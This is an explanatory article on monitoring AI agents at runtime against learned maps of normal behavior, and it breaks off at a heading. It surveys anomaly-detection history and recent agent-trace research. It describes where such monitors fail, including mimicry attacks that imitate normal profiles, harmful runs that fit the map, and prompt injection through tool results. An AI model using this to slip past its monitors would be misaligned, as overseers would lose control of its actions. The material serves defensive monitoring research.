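# Monitoring AI agents at runtime against a learned map of their normal behavior

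## What is a map of normal behavior, and where does the idea come from?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions and receiving their results. Today it is usually a language model connected to other software. The model only writes text, but some of that text is a request to use the other software, such as to search a database, edit a file or send a message. Each request is called a tool call, and it names a tool and supplies arguments, for instance a refund tool with an order number and an amount. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action, and this repeats until the task ends. One execution of a task from start to end is called a run, and the recorded sequence of its steps is called its trace.

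*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is its result. The agent is a policy π, a function that takes the history, the objective *G* and the set of available tools *T*, and returns the next action: *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*). Because the history is an input to π, everything the agent has read so far can influence what it does next.

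Traces accumulate quickly and many look alike, so they can be used to learn a behavior map. This is a graph in which each node is a kind of step and each edge is a transition that the agent has made from one kind to another, often with a probability attached. While the agent works on a new task, a monitor follows the run through the graph and raises a flag when the run makes a transition that the graph lacks or that past runs rarely made. The monitor can do this from outside the agent. Liu and colleagues collect tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, because whoever watches an agent often has no access to its prompts or internal reasoning.

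A learned map is attractive because it needs only examples of ordinary work, so nobody has to write down in advance what the agent must not do. Liu and colleagues argue that rule sets for agents take a great deal of manual work and still leave gaps, because attacks keep changing. Other methods also depend on written requirements. Runtime verification checks a running system against a requirement, and shielding blocks actions that could break one. The weakness of a learned map is that it records only what is usual, so it can't show whether an action is harmful.

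### A refund agent and its hundred runs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, check it against the refund policy, issue a refund, and email the customer. The shop has recorded 100 runs, and counting how often one step came right after another gives the following map.

| From | To | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| start | look-up | 100 |
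| look-up | policy check | 90 |
| look-up | email | 10 |
| policy check | refund | 60 |
| policy check | email | 30 |
| refund | email | 60 |
| email | end | 100 |

Only three routes fit these counts. In 60 runs the agent looked up the order, checked the policy, paid the refund and told the customer. In 30 it looked up the order, checked the policy and emailed the customer to refuse the refund. In the other 10 it emailed the customer right after the look-up, perhaps to ask for the right order number because the one it had did not exist.

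This kind of map is called a directly-follows graph, and it is about the simplest behavior map there is. It has one node for each kind of step and an edge wherever one kind came right after another. With four tools, a start and an end, there are 25 possible transitions (from the start or any tool to any tool or the end), and the hundred runs used 7 of them. A monitor can flag a new run that makes any of the other 18, such as going directly from look-up to refund.

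### Unusual runs and harmful runs

An anomaly is a run that is unusual according to the map, whether or not it does any harm. A violation is a run that breaks a stated safety requirement, and it may look normal on the map.

Suppose the order database times out and the refund agent looks up the same order again. No recorded run has two look-ups in a row, so this is an anomaly, but it is harmless. Now suppose the agent looks up an order, checks the policy, refunds $900 on a $90 purchase and emails the customer. This is clearly a violation, but it isn't an anomaly, because it follows the most common route on the map and the map doesn't record the refund amount. The run that skips the policy check is both an anomaly and a violation, if the shop requires the check. Monitoring against a learned map depends on enough violations also being anomalies, and on not too many harmless runs being anomalies.

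Four numbers measure how well this approach works. Suppose a test has 100 runs, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 15 of the harmful runs and 8 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful: 15 of 23, or about 65%.
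- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful run above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Recall is calculated only from harmful runs and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so a change in the proportion of harmful runs doesn't affect either. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all runs that are harmful. If harmful runs are much rarer than one in five, most flags may be false even with a good monitor. AUROC is calculated from the scores without setting a threshold for raising a flag.

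### From user profiles to program profiles

The idea comes from computer security and is much older than language models. Security researchers have long had two ways to look for intruders. Misuse detection searches for patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection allows for new attacks by looking for behavior that differs from what the system normally does.

Dorothy Denning gave anomaly detection its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Computers of the time already kept audit records of which user had run which command on which file. Denning's hypothesis was that someone who breaks into a system, or abuses it from inside, will use it in ways that stand out in those records. Her model therefore keeps profiles of how a given user or program normally uses a given object. Each profile tracks a measured quantity, such as the number of failed passwords in an hour, and includes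 a statistical rule for deciding when a new value is abnormal.

One of her rules takes the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values can lie that far out, whatever their distribution, so a limit of four standard deviations flags at most 6.25% of normal observations. Another rule uses a Markov model, in which each kind of event is a state and a matrix records the frequency of transitions between states. The rule flags a new event as abnormal if its probability given the previous event is too low. With tool calls in place of user commands, this model is a behavior map.

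A profile of a user becomes wrong whenever the user installs new software, starts a new project or changes habits. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead. They took the name from the immune system, which has to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and asked what "self" might mean for a running program.

Forrest and colleagues described a program's normal behavior by the order of its system calls. A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for instance to open a file, read from it or start another program. A running program can do little damage except through system calls, so the record of those calls is a natural thing to monitor. Agents are similar in that they reach the outside world through their tool calls. Forrest and colleagues studied only privileged programs, which have access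 to more of the machine than a user's own programs and do a narrower range of things.

### The window method, worked through

Normal behavior can be defined by short stretches of calls, which recur from run to run. The complete sequence of calls can't define it, because almost every run of a sizable program is new as a whole. Forrest and colleagues slid a window along the trace of calls and recorded, for each call, which calls had followed it one place later, two places later, and so on up to *k*.

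Take their own example with *k* = 3, and let this be the normal trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use. Nothing in the method depends on what the calls mean.) Sliding the window over the trace gives this database:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
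|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Now a new trace arrives in which the fourth call is open where it used to be mmap:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in this trace are missing from the database. The first open is followed by another open three places later, and read is followed by an open two places later. The new open, in fourth place, has an open right after it and getrlimit two places after it. A trace of length *L* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%. Changing one call affects pairs on both sides of it, which is why small changes have such a strong effect when windows are short.

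The method also accepts some sequences that never occurred in the normal trace. In the new trace, the first mmap is followed by open, open and getrlimit. No mmap in the normal trace was followed by those three calls in that order, but the method reports no mismatch there because each call had followed some mmap at the same distance. One mmap had open immediately after it, and another had open two places later and getrlimit three places later. The database stores each pair separately and doesn't record which pairs occurred together. With *k* = 1, only the first column is left, and that column is a directly-follows graph.

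### What the profile caught

The main test was sendmail, a large and varied program that delivered email on Unix machines and had several well-documented security holes. Forrest and colleagues composed 112 messages, including very long, bounced and forwarded ones, to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could think of. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the database held only about 1,500 entries, each a pair of calls with a distance. In a plotted stretch of 10,000 calls, almost all the new patterns appeared within the first 3,000. They estimated that the database covered about 0.00005% of the possible patterns of the roughly 180 Unix system calls, but noted that sendmail could never produce most of those patterns.

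This small profile was also specific to its program. When other common programs were compared with the sendmail database, again with a window of six, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs were mismatches. The attack figures below are for the longest window used, eleven calls, and each trace is compared with the profile of the program involved.

| What happened | Kind of event | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
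| A special sendmail option appends a message to a protected file | successful attack | 5.2% |
| An overlong log entry overwrites part of the running sendmail | successful attack, four traces | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| The print program lpr overwrites a file of the attacker's choice | successful attack | 2.2% |
| A message to an old address called "decode" creates or changes a file | successful attack | 0.3% |
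| An attack script known as sm5x | failed attack | 2.7% |
| An attack script known as sm565a | failed attack | 0.6% |
| Two accounts forward mail to each other in a circle | fault, no attacker | 2.3% |

Every one of these events was detectable, including attacks that the database had no information about. This was remarkable for a method that ignores the arguments of the calls and only counts pairs, which is why so much later work started from this method.

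But the size of an anomaly is a poor guide to the harm behind it. In the table, the forwarding loop, which involved no attack, scored higher than two of the four successful attacks. Forrest and colleagues would have liked errors to deviate less than intrusions do, but they had to make an exception for the "decode" and lpr attacks.

There is even less evidence about how the method handles harmless behavior. Sendmail's normal messages were bound to give zero mismatches because the researchers kept adding unmatched patterns to the database until none were left. They set no threshold and measured no false positive rate on a working mail server, and they say real mail traffic still needs study. A follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), collected normal behavior in two ways, by exercising programs artificially and by tracing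 them in live use.

Forrest and colleagues stated two assumptions behind their method. The first is that a program's calls are locally consistent, which they thought likely because the code of most programs is static and the calls sit at fixed places in it. The second is that an exploit will make the program do something unusual over a short stretch of calls. The method misses intrusions that don't do this. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't make privileged programs behave unusually, and neither does one who exploits a race condition by seizing a file after a privileged program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. Later researchers showed that attackers can also deliberately shape their calls to resemble the profile, a technique known as mimicry.

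### Learning an automaton, and deriving one from code

A database of windows is a list of fragments, so it doesn't show where a program is in its work. The natural solution is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with labeled transitions between them, which a monitor can follow one call at a time. Earlier research had suggested that learning such an automaton from traces would take too much computation. In 2001, Sekar, Bendre and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem in *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*.

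The hard part of learning an automaton is knowing when two moments in a trace are the same state. If open appears twice in a trace, the name alone doesn't show whether the program was in the same place both times. Sekar and colleagues solved this by using the program counter, the memory address of the instruction being executed, as the state at each system call. Two calls then share a state if they come from the same line of the program, but identical calls from different lines do not. Because states no longer have to be inferred, learning takes only a constant amount of time per call, and a typical program's automaton takes up a few kilobytes.

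The refund agent, for example, sends email in three situations: after a refund, after a refusal, and after a failed look-up. The table above has a single node for all three. If the agent were an ordinary program with a separate line of code for each email, the program counter would distinguish the three situations without extra work.

In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, also from 2001, David Wagner and Drew Dean derived the model from the program's code instead of learning it from runs of the program. For every system call, their analysis lists all the calls that could come next on any path through the code. The result is again a graph of permitted transitions, but it includes every path the program can take, however rare. A transition outside the graph must come from something other than the program's own code, such as code an attacker has inserted into memory. The method therefore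 raises no false alarms unless the analysis itself contains errors.

This is the strongest guarantee anyone in this line of work has offered, but it requires the graph to include every part of the program, even those no honest user ever uses. One attack in the table used a special sendmail option to append a message to a protected file. Because the option was part of sendmail, an automaton derived from the code has to accept the calls it leads to. The learned profile showed 5.2% mismatches because those calls had never appeared in normal use. By contrast, a derived model is good at catching attacks like the overlong log entry, in which the attacker's own machine code runs inside sendmail.

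The simpler versions of Wagner and Dean's model also allow some paths that the real program cannot take, such as entering a function from one place and returning to another. A stricter version tracks where each function must return, but it slowed some programs too much to be practical. One of the simpler versions, the digraph model (short for "directed graph"), stores only which call may directly follow which, so it is a directly-follows graph built from code instead of traces.

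A learned map is too narrow if the training runs missed some legitimate behavior, and these gaps can cause false alarms. A model derived from the program's code has the opposite problem. It allows everything the program can do, including anything harmful, so it misses attacks that use those paths. It also doesn't record frequencies, so a path the program takes a thousand times a day looks the same as one it has never taken.

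### Process mining

Another group of researchers developed nearly the same idea while working with business software. Companies keep logs of orders, insurance claims and building permits, in which each entry names a case, an activity and a time. Process mining techniques use these logs to reconstruct the process that was actually followed. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) lists three uses for them: discovering a process model, checking whether recorded events conform to a given model, and adding information about bottlenecks, decisions and resources to a model. The second use, called conformance checking, works by replaying each recorded case on the model.

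In 2005 van der Aalst and de Medeiros, in *Process Mining and Security*, proposed using these techniques against intruders and fraudsters. They objected that short patterns of the kind Forrest had introduced ignore the structure of a process, in particular which steps cause others and which can run in parallel. They used the α-algorithm, which infers these relations from the directly-follows pairs.

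Suppose a log contains cases with three different sequences of steps: ABCD, ACBD and AED. B sometimes comes right after A, but A never comes right after B, so the algorithm treats A as a cause of B. B and C appear next to each other in both orders, so it treats them as parallel. B and E never appear next to each other, so it treats them as alternatives. From these relations it builds a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places between the steps. A step can happen only when every place that leads into it holds a token. When the step happens, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places after it.

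A case that goes A, B, D shows the benefit. A directly-follows graph of the log has an edge from A to B and another from B to D, so it accepts the case even though step C never happened. In the Petri net, D needs a token that only C or E can supply, so the replay cannot continue. A plain directly-follows graph can easily miss that a step is required when the step runs in parallel with others.

Van der Aalst and de Medeiros applied the method to a web shop. The algorithm constructed the net from four acceptable sequences of customer actions, from entering the site to checking out or canceling. They then replayed two new orders. The first order's full sequence had never occurred in the log, but it passed because every step had the tokens it needed. In the second, the customer filled in the payment and delivery details and the shop processed the order without the password step. This left two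 unused tokens in front of "Provide Password". The replay both detected the problem and located it, and it can do so while a case is still in progress.

They noted that the net captures order but not data, a limit that applies to nearly every map of this type. The net can contain a loop, but it doesn't restrict how many times a customer can repeat it. That is harmless for a shopping basket, but if the loop were a series of login attempts, somebody would have to add a maximum by hand.

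Van der Aalst and de Medeiros also considered checking just one fragment of the web shop's process, namely that the password step leads to the processing of the order. This relation still held when computed over all six sequences together, acceptable and faulty, because processing came right after the password step in several cases and the reverse never happened. Only replaying the cases one by one exposed the order without a password, since statistics over a whole log can hide a single faulty run.

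They expected operators to maintain the map. When a harmless case doesn't fit, the operator adds it to the log and runs the algorithm again. When a case that once seemed fine turns out to be a breach, the operator removes it from the log. This is convenient, but it makes the map's quality depend on someone's judgment about what belongs in the log.

### What is different about language-model agents

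Researchers have applied this construction to language-model agents almost unchanged. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds directly-follows graphs from twelve public collections of agent traces, covering coding, web browsing, desktop work and customer service. It calls the construction classical and says the new finding is how well it suits agents. Once each message is reduced to a kind of step, each collection contains 6 to 42 kinds, and the resulting graphs have 7 to 43 states. Knowing the previous step removes 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy.

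That much order is surprising in systems whose next action can depend on everything they have read. Forrest and colleagues could explain the regularity of sendmail by its static code. An agent's code is mostly the loop around the model, and the model determines which tool comes next. Nobody can derive the possible paths from the model's weights as Wagner and Dean derived them from a program, so their guarantee of no false alarms does not carry over to agents. Agents also have no equivalent of the program counter that Sekar and colleagues used to define states, so whoever builds a map for an agent has to decide which moments count as the same state.

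Cho and colleagues suggest that tools, tasks and prompts constrain an agent's paths when code does not. They built a single graph from the traces of four language models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and replayed each model's traces on it. The replay fitness, the share of steps in a trace that the graph can follow, was 1.000 for every model, but a high score was to be expected because the graph had been built from those same traces. Graphs built separately for each model shared most of their transitions, which is a stronger hint that the tools shape the map more than the model does, at least on that benchmark. Cho and colleagues limit their claim to agents with structured tool calls, and expect the map to be less compact for agents with a much larger set of actions.

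An agent's tasks also vary more than a mail program's. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. For someone with ankle pain and psychological distress, it can acceptably consult the orthopedics and psychiatry tools in either order. Another patient needs neither tool. An order of steps that is strange for one request may be routine for the next, and a map that pools all requests can't distinguish the two cases.

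Forrest and colleagues deliberately left out the arguments of system calls to see how far the simplest definition of normal behavior would go, and accepted that some attacks would show up only in those arguments. With agents, leaving out the equivalent text would lose much more of the meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore require a normal run to use its tools in an order that fits earlier runs and to have content that makes sense from step to step. For example, their hospital agent can follow a familiar sequence of tools but wrongly refer a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. An agent also reads what its tools return, which may include a planted instruction to disregard earlier commands and do something else. This is known as prompt injection, and it has no counterpart in a list of system calls.

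The refund agent's model fills in the amount, the account that receives the money and the wording of the email. None of the seven transitions in the table records any of these.

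## How is such a map built from records of what an agent did?

Building a behavior map takes five steps. The builder collects traces, chooses an abstraction (the rule that turns each raw step into one of the map's nodes), draws the edges, estimates their probabilities, and tests the map on runs that weren't used to build it. Choosing the abstraction takes the most judgment, because later steps can't recover what it leaves out. For example, the map can record refund amounts only if the builder plans for them when choosing the abstraction.

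### Collecting the traces

Agent logs come in many formats. Some are lists of chat messages, and others are lists of tool calls or alternating passages of reasoning and action. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 traces from 21 public benchmarks and converted each one into a single stream of instructions, messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. A step in this format is one model output, together with any tool calls it contains and their results. They threw out runs with fewer than five steps, as well as runs that don't form a single sequence because they branched or involved several agents.

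The builder also has to decide which runs count as normal. Cho and colleagues learned from both successful and failed runs. One of their twelve collections holds 2,000 traces of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs, and more than 80% of those runs failed. A map of the successful runs had 9 states and 16 transitions, while a map of the failed runs had 25 states and 60 transitions. A monitor that learned only from the successful runs would therefore flag much of what this agent usually does. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the maps of successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often the agent took each transition.

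### Choosing the nodes

The simplest node is the name of a tool. Cho and colleagues define a function φ that maps each message to one of a finite set of activities. If the message contains a tool call, the activity is the tool's name. If not, φ uses an action label or a command in a code block if there is one, and otherwise the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user: text". SWE-agent's traces contained 175 different raw commands, so the researchers sorted them into a few categories, such as search, navigate, edit and execute, and ended up with 24 activities.

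The nodes can be coarser or finer. For an airline's customer-service agent, a map that distinguishes only roles and types of content has 6 states, and one that also distinguishes tools has 18. The smaller map clearly shows two loops, one in which the agent calls tools and reads the results and one in which it talks to the customer. But it doesn't distinguish between tools, so looking up a booking and canceling it would be the same step. Replay fitness doesn't help in choosing between the maps, because it was at least 0.999 at every level of detail tested, and even a map with a single node would fit everything.

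Nodes can also be built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any given moment. The builder picks the predicates, and each combination of truth values becomes a node, so *n* predicates give up to 2ⁿ nodes. ProbGuard, a monitor its developers tested on robots and self-driving cars, uses predicates such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". These two give four nodes, and the one where both are true is dangerous. For the refund agent, "the refund exceeds the purchase price" would be a useful predicate. The $900 refund on a $90 purchase would then lead to a node that no normal run had visited.

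Predicates like these build safety into the map, but someone has to think of them first, which removes part of the appeal of a learned map. Cho and colleagues note that no ready-made predicates exist for agent traces in general. One recent method, TriCEGAR, uses decision trees to derive predicates from agents' logs.

Tool names make poor labels for nodes when one tool can do almost anything. An agent with a command line can read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger through the same tool. It is better here for each node to stand for a subgoal, meaning what the agent is trying to achieve with the step. But a tool call has no field for its purpose, so something has to read the step and label it with a subgoal.

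In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared vocabulary of activities such as "request confirmation", and labels each turn with one of them, so replies that differ only in wording share a node. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups texts by similarity instead. It describes an access-control agent whose map had only three nodes. A map of tool or component names would show all 98 outputs of the agent's answer node as the same, but grouping them by similarity produced five clusters. The 58 outputs in the largest cluster followed a rule of allowing access unless the request was both unauthorized and untrusted, and another 37 outputs were apologies and refusals.

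### ATLAS: a language model names the steps

The most complete example of subgoal labeling comes from *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026). It studied a penetration-testing agent, which tries to break into a computer to find its weaknesses. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and attacked 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. On each machine, it started as an ordinary user and tried to gain full control. The researchers recorded 20 runs per machine, each with at most 20 turns.

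The same language model then turned the traces into labels in three stages:

1. It read the steps of all 20 runs and proposed categories for the agent's actions and for the machine's responses. A response category combines the value of the output with what the output concerns, as in "exploitable file" or "exploitable sudo" (sudo is the Linux command for acting as the administrator).
2. It merged categories that meant the same thing.
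3. It went through each run again and gave every step one action category and one response category from the merged list.

An older algorithm called Alergia then learned a Markov chain from the labeled runs. Alergia starts with a tree of all the runs and merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no clear difference in what happens after them. Two steps with the same label can remain separate nodes if they tend to be followed by different steps.

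On one machine, the ordinary user could run any command as administrator without a password, and the agent could discover this by listing its permissions. In the learned chain, the agent took full control immediately after this discovery only 30% of the time, and otherwise it explored further first. This pattern would be hard to see in any single trace.

The chains for two other machines had 57 and 41 states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut both to 7 states to make them readable, mainly by removing or merging exploration that wasn't essential to success. The short versions are good for explaining a strategy but would be poor monitors, since a monitor has to recognize ordinary exploration as normal.

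These chains are built from little data. Twenty runs of up to 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, so a chain with 57 states averages at most about seven visits per state, and its probabilities are rough. The researchers didn't measure how well the chains fit new runs, and they leave runtime monitoring to future work.

One experiment tested whether the chains contain useful knowledge by using them to guide two much smaller language models through the same attacks. In the most successful version, a program followed the chain during the attack and suggested one action at a time. After each action, the small model assigned the result to one of the known categories so that the program could update its position in the chain. With this help, the smaller of the two models succeeded in 17 of 60 runs instead of 3, and the larger in 23 instead of 1. The program also watched for repetition and dead ends,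 so not all of the gain is due to the chain. But the results show that a small model can label steps while a run is in progress, which a monitor with subgoal nodes would need to do.

### Drawing the edges

Once every step has a label, Cho and colleagues build the graph in three stages. The refund agent's hundred runs can serve as an example.

The first step is to build a prefix tree. Each node stands for one way a run can begin, and runs share a path for as long as they are identical. The agent's three routes all begin with the look-up, and two of them also share the policy check. The tree has seven nodes: the start, one each for the look-up, the policy check and the refund, and three for the email, because the agent can reach the email in three ways. A prefix tree accepts exactly the beginnings that appear in the recorded runs and contains no loops, so almost any new run of a complex agent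 would soon take a step that is not in the tree.

The next step is to merge all nodes that have the same last activity. Two nodes *q* and *q*′ merge exactly when κ(*q*) = κ(*q*′), where κ(*q*) is the activity on the edge into *q*. This turns the three email nodes into one, adds up the counts on the edges, and leaves five nodes. The result is the directly-follows graph from the earlier table, except that it has no node for the end of a run. A run may end at any node, so the graph accepts a run in which the agent pays the refund and then stops without telling the customer. The earlier table would rule out such a run, because it has no edge from refund to end.

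The last step is to drop every transition that occurred only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its node. Suppose a 101st run contains a repeated look-up after a timeout. The edge from look-up to look-up has a count of one, and look-up has other continuations, so the edge is removed. This keeps one-off digressions off the map, including a harmful step that occurred once in the training runs, but a harmful step that occurred twice stays. The filter never removes nodes, so a tool that the agent used only once may keep its node but lose the only edge leading to it.

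Cho and colleagues prove two theorems about this construction. The first is that merging preserves fitness: every trace that the prefix tree accepts is still accepted afterward, because merging keeps every edge of the tree and so the trace's path still exists. Only the final filter can break that path. The second theorem is that the graph is deterministic and has exactly |*A*| + 1 states, where |*A*| is the number of activities. There is one state for each possible last activity, plus the start. An edge labeled with activity *a* always leads to the state for *a*, so no state has two outgoing edges with the same label.

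Merging also lets the graph accept runs that nobody has recorded. In their example, a trace goes user, search, edit, search, execute. The prefix tree has two search nodes, which the merge combines into one. This creates a loop between search and edit, so the graph also accepts a run that goes around the loop five times or skips the edit. Without this generalization, a map could hardly be used on new runs, because 1,730 of the 2,000 SWE-agent traces followed distinct paths.

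The final graph depends only on how often each activity followed another, so a program could build it by counting those pairs directly. The prefix tree is useful mainly because other learning algorithms start from the same tree and merge it differently.

### Why examples alone can't settle the map

A theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 explains why no merging rule is right in general. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of sequences. A learner receives sequences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the correct language. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The languages that finite automata describe form such a class.

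For example, suppose the refund agent sometimes repeats a look-up after a timeout, and the shop has recorded runs with one, two and three look-ups. The software may allow at most three look-ups, or it may allow any number. If the learner guesses that there is no limit and the true limit is three, no later run can correct the mistake, because every run the agent can produce fits the guess. But if the learner always guesses that the limit is the largest number recorded so far, it will never be right when there is no limit.

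Negative examples would solve the problem. One would be a sequence with four look-ups, labeled as something the agent can't produce. But logs contain only positive examples, because they record only what the agent did. Even failed and harmful runs are positive examples, since the agent produced them. In practice, a map learned from logs will accept some sequences that the agent would never produce, reject some that it will produce, or both. Cho and colleagues accept this limit. They recover the directly-follows graph of the observed traces and don't claim to recover the process that generated them.

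Their comparison of algorithms shows both kinds of error. They learned from 80% of each collection and tested on the rest.

| Collection | Kind of work | Traces | States, last-activity merge | States, Alergia | States, RPNI | Fitness, RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | several agents | 184 | 9 | 12 | 971 | 0.98 |
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 | 0.76 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 | 0.65 |
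| Mind2Web | web browsing | 500 | 8 | 8 | 476 | 0.97 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 382 | 1.00 |
| AgentNet | desktop | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 | 0.74 |
| OSWorld | desktop | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 | 0.71 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 | 0.93 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 | 0.84 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 | 0.84 |
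| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 | 0.49 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 899 | 0.98 |

On the test traces, the last-activity maps had a replay fitness of 0.997 to 1.000, and Alergia's had 0.999 to 1.000. RPNI is a classic algorithm designed to learn from both positive and negative examples. Without negative examples, the version in this comparison merged very little and hit its 120-second limit on most collections. It produced huge maps that nearly memorize the training runs and often fail on new ones. The comparison isn't really fair to RPNI, but anyone who works from logs will also lack negative examples. A related algorithm, EDSM, made the opposite error and merged everything into one state that accepts any sequence.

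Alergia is the more serious competitor because it was designed to learn from positive examples. It needed one to six times as many states to reach about the same fitness. Its statistical test becomes stricter with more data, so on large collections it keeps nodes separate even when they have the same continuations and differ only slightly in how often each one occurs.

By the second theorem, the last-activity maps have 7 to 43 states because the abstraction produced 6 to 42 activities, so their small size is not in itself a discovery about agents. The state counts also stayed the same across five random splits of the data, but this only requires every activity to appear each time. The main finding is that maps this small fit new runs while still excluding a great deal. On the eight collections of real traces with usable success or safety labels, they rejected all random sequences and at least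 99.9% of real traces whose steps had been shuffled.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In seven collections, the maps rejected 93% to 100% of traces in which two neighboring steps were swapped. When a single step was missing, they rejected 98% of traces in SWE-smith but only 61% in tau2-bench telecom. This is partly because removing the last step always leaves an acceptable trace. The low rate still matters for safety, because leaving out a required check is one of the more obvious ways for an agent to break a rule.

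### From counts to probabilities

The obvious estimate of a transition's probability is its share of all departures from its starting node. The refund agent left the look-up 100 times, 90 of them for the policy check, so the estimate for that transition is 0.9. But every transition that hasn't occurred gets a probability of zero. A monitor usually scores a step by its surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a step with probability zero has infinite surprise. A run with a single harmless new transition would then get the worst possible score, and the monitor couldn't rank it against a run with ten new transitions.

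Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to every count:

P(*a* | *q*) = (C(*q*, *a*) + α) / (C(*q*) + α × |*A*|)

Here C(*q*, *a*) is the number of times activity *a* followed state *q*, C(*q*) is the total number of departures from *q*, and |*A*| is the number of options. Cho and colleagues use α = 1. After a look-up, the refund agent has five options, namely the four tools and the end of the run. The smoothed probabilities are:

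- policy check: (90 + 1) / (100 + 5) = 0.867, a surprise of 0.2 bits;
- email: (10 + 1) / 105 = 0.105, a surprise of 3.3 bits;
- refund, another look-up, or the end: 1 / 105 = 0.0095 each, a surprise of 6.7 bits.

A smaller α makes a monitor react more strongly to something new. With α = 0.1, an unseen transition from the look-up has a surprise of about 10 bits instead of 6.7. Surprise also depends on how often the agent has visited the node. If it had visited a node only twice and done the same thing both times, an unseen transition would have a probability of 1/7 and a surprise of just 2.8 bits. This is reasonable, since two visits are weak evidence of what is normal, but it makes a monitor least sensitive in the parts of the map where the agent rarely goes.

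Cho and colleagues prove that the error in a node's estimated probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to the node. The error is the largest difference between the estimated and true probability of any set of next steps. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 24 activities, a node needs about 49,000 visits before their formula limits the error to 0.1, plus a small term for the smoothing, with 95% confidence. The SWE-agent collection has roughly 110,000 steps for 25 states, and half of all visits go to a single state. The actual errors are probably much smaller than the formula allows, but the rate helps explain why small maps work better than large ones, which spread the same visits over many more nodes.

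### How many traces are enough?

A harmless transition that is missing from the map will cause a false alarm when it occurs. Cho and colleagues calculate how many traces it takes to find all *r* transitions, assuming that traces are independent samples of the same behavior and that each transition appears in at least a share *p*_min of runs.

The chance that *N* runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − *p*_min)^*N*, which is no more than e^(−*N* × *p*_min). The chance that they miss at least one of the *r* transitions is no more than *r* times that. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

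*N* ≥ ln(*r*/δ) / *p*_min

The SWE-agent map has 51 transitions. If each appears in at least 1% of runs and the acceptable risk is 5%, then ln(51/0.05) ≈ 6.93, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 693 traces. This requirement depends far more on how rare the transitions are than on how many there are. Doubling the number of transitions raises it only to about 762 traces, but if the rarest transitions appear in 0.1% of runs, it rises to about 6,930.

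The bound does not cover transitions rarer than *p*_min. A transition that appears in one run in a thousand has a 50% chance of being absent from 693 traces, and an agent may have many such transitions. With SWE-agent, for example, replay fitness reached 0.99 after 240 training traces, but rare commands kept adding new states until about 1,200 traces, well beyond the 693 in the calculation.

The formula also applies to the graph before the final filter, which drops most transitions seen only once. If every transition must appear in at least two traces to be safe from the filter, a similar calculation gives about 920 traces instead of 693.

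Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raises the number of traces required by only about 11% on average. Violations of the assumption that all traces sample the same behavior are harder to correct. If the shop gives its agent a new tool, or customers start asking for different things, the old traces no longer show how the agent behaves, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

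### Is the last step enough?

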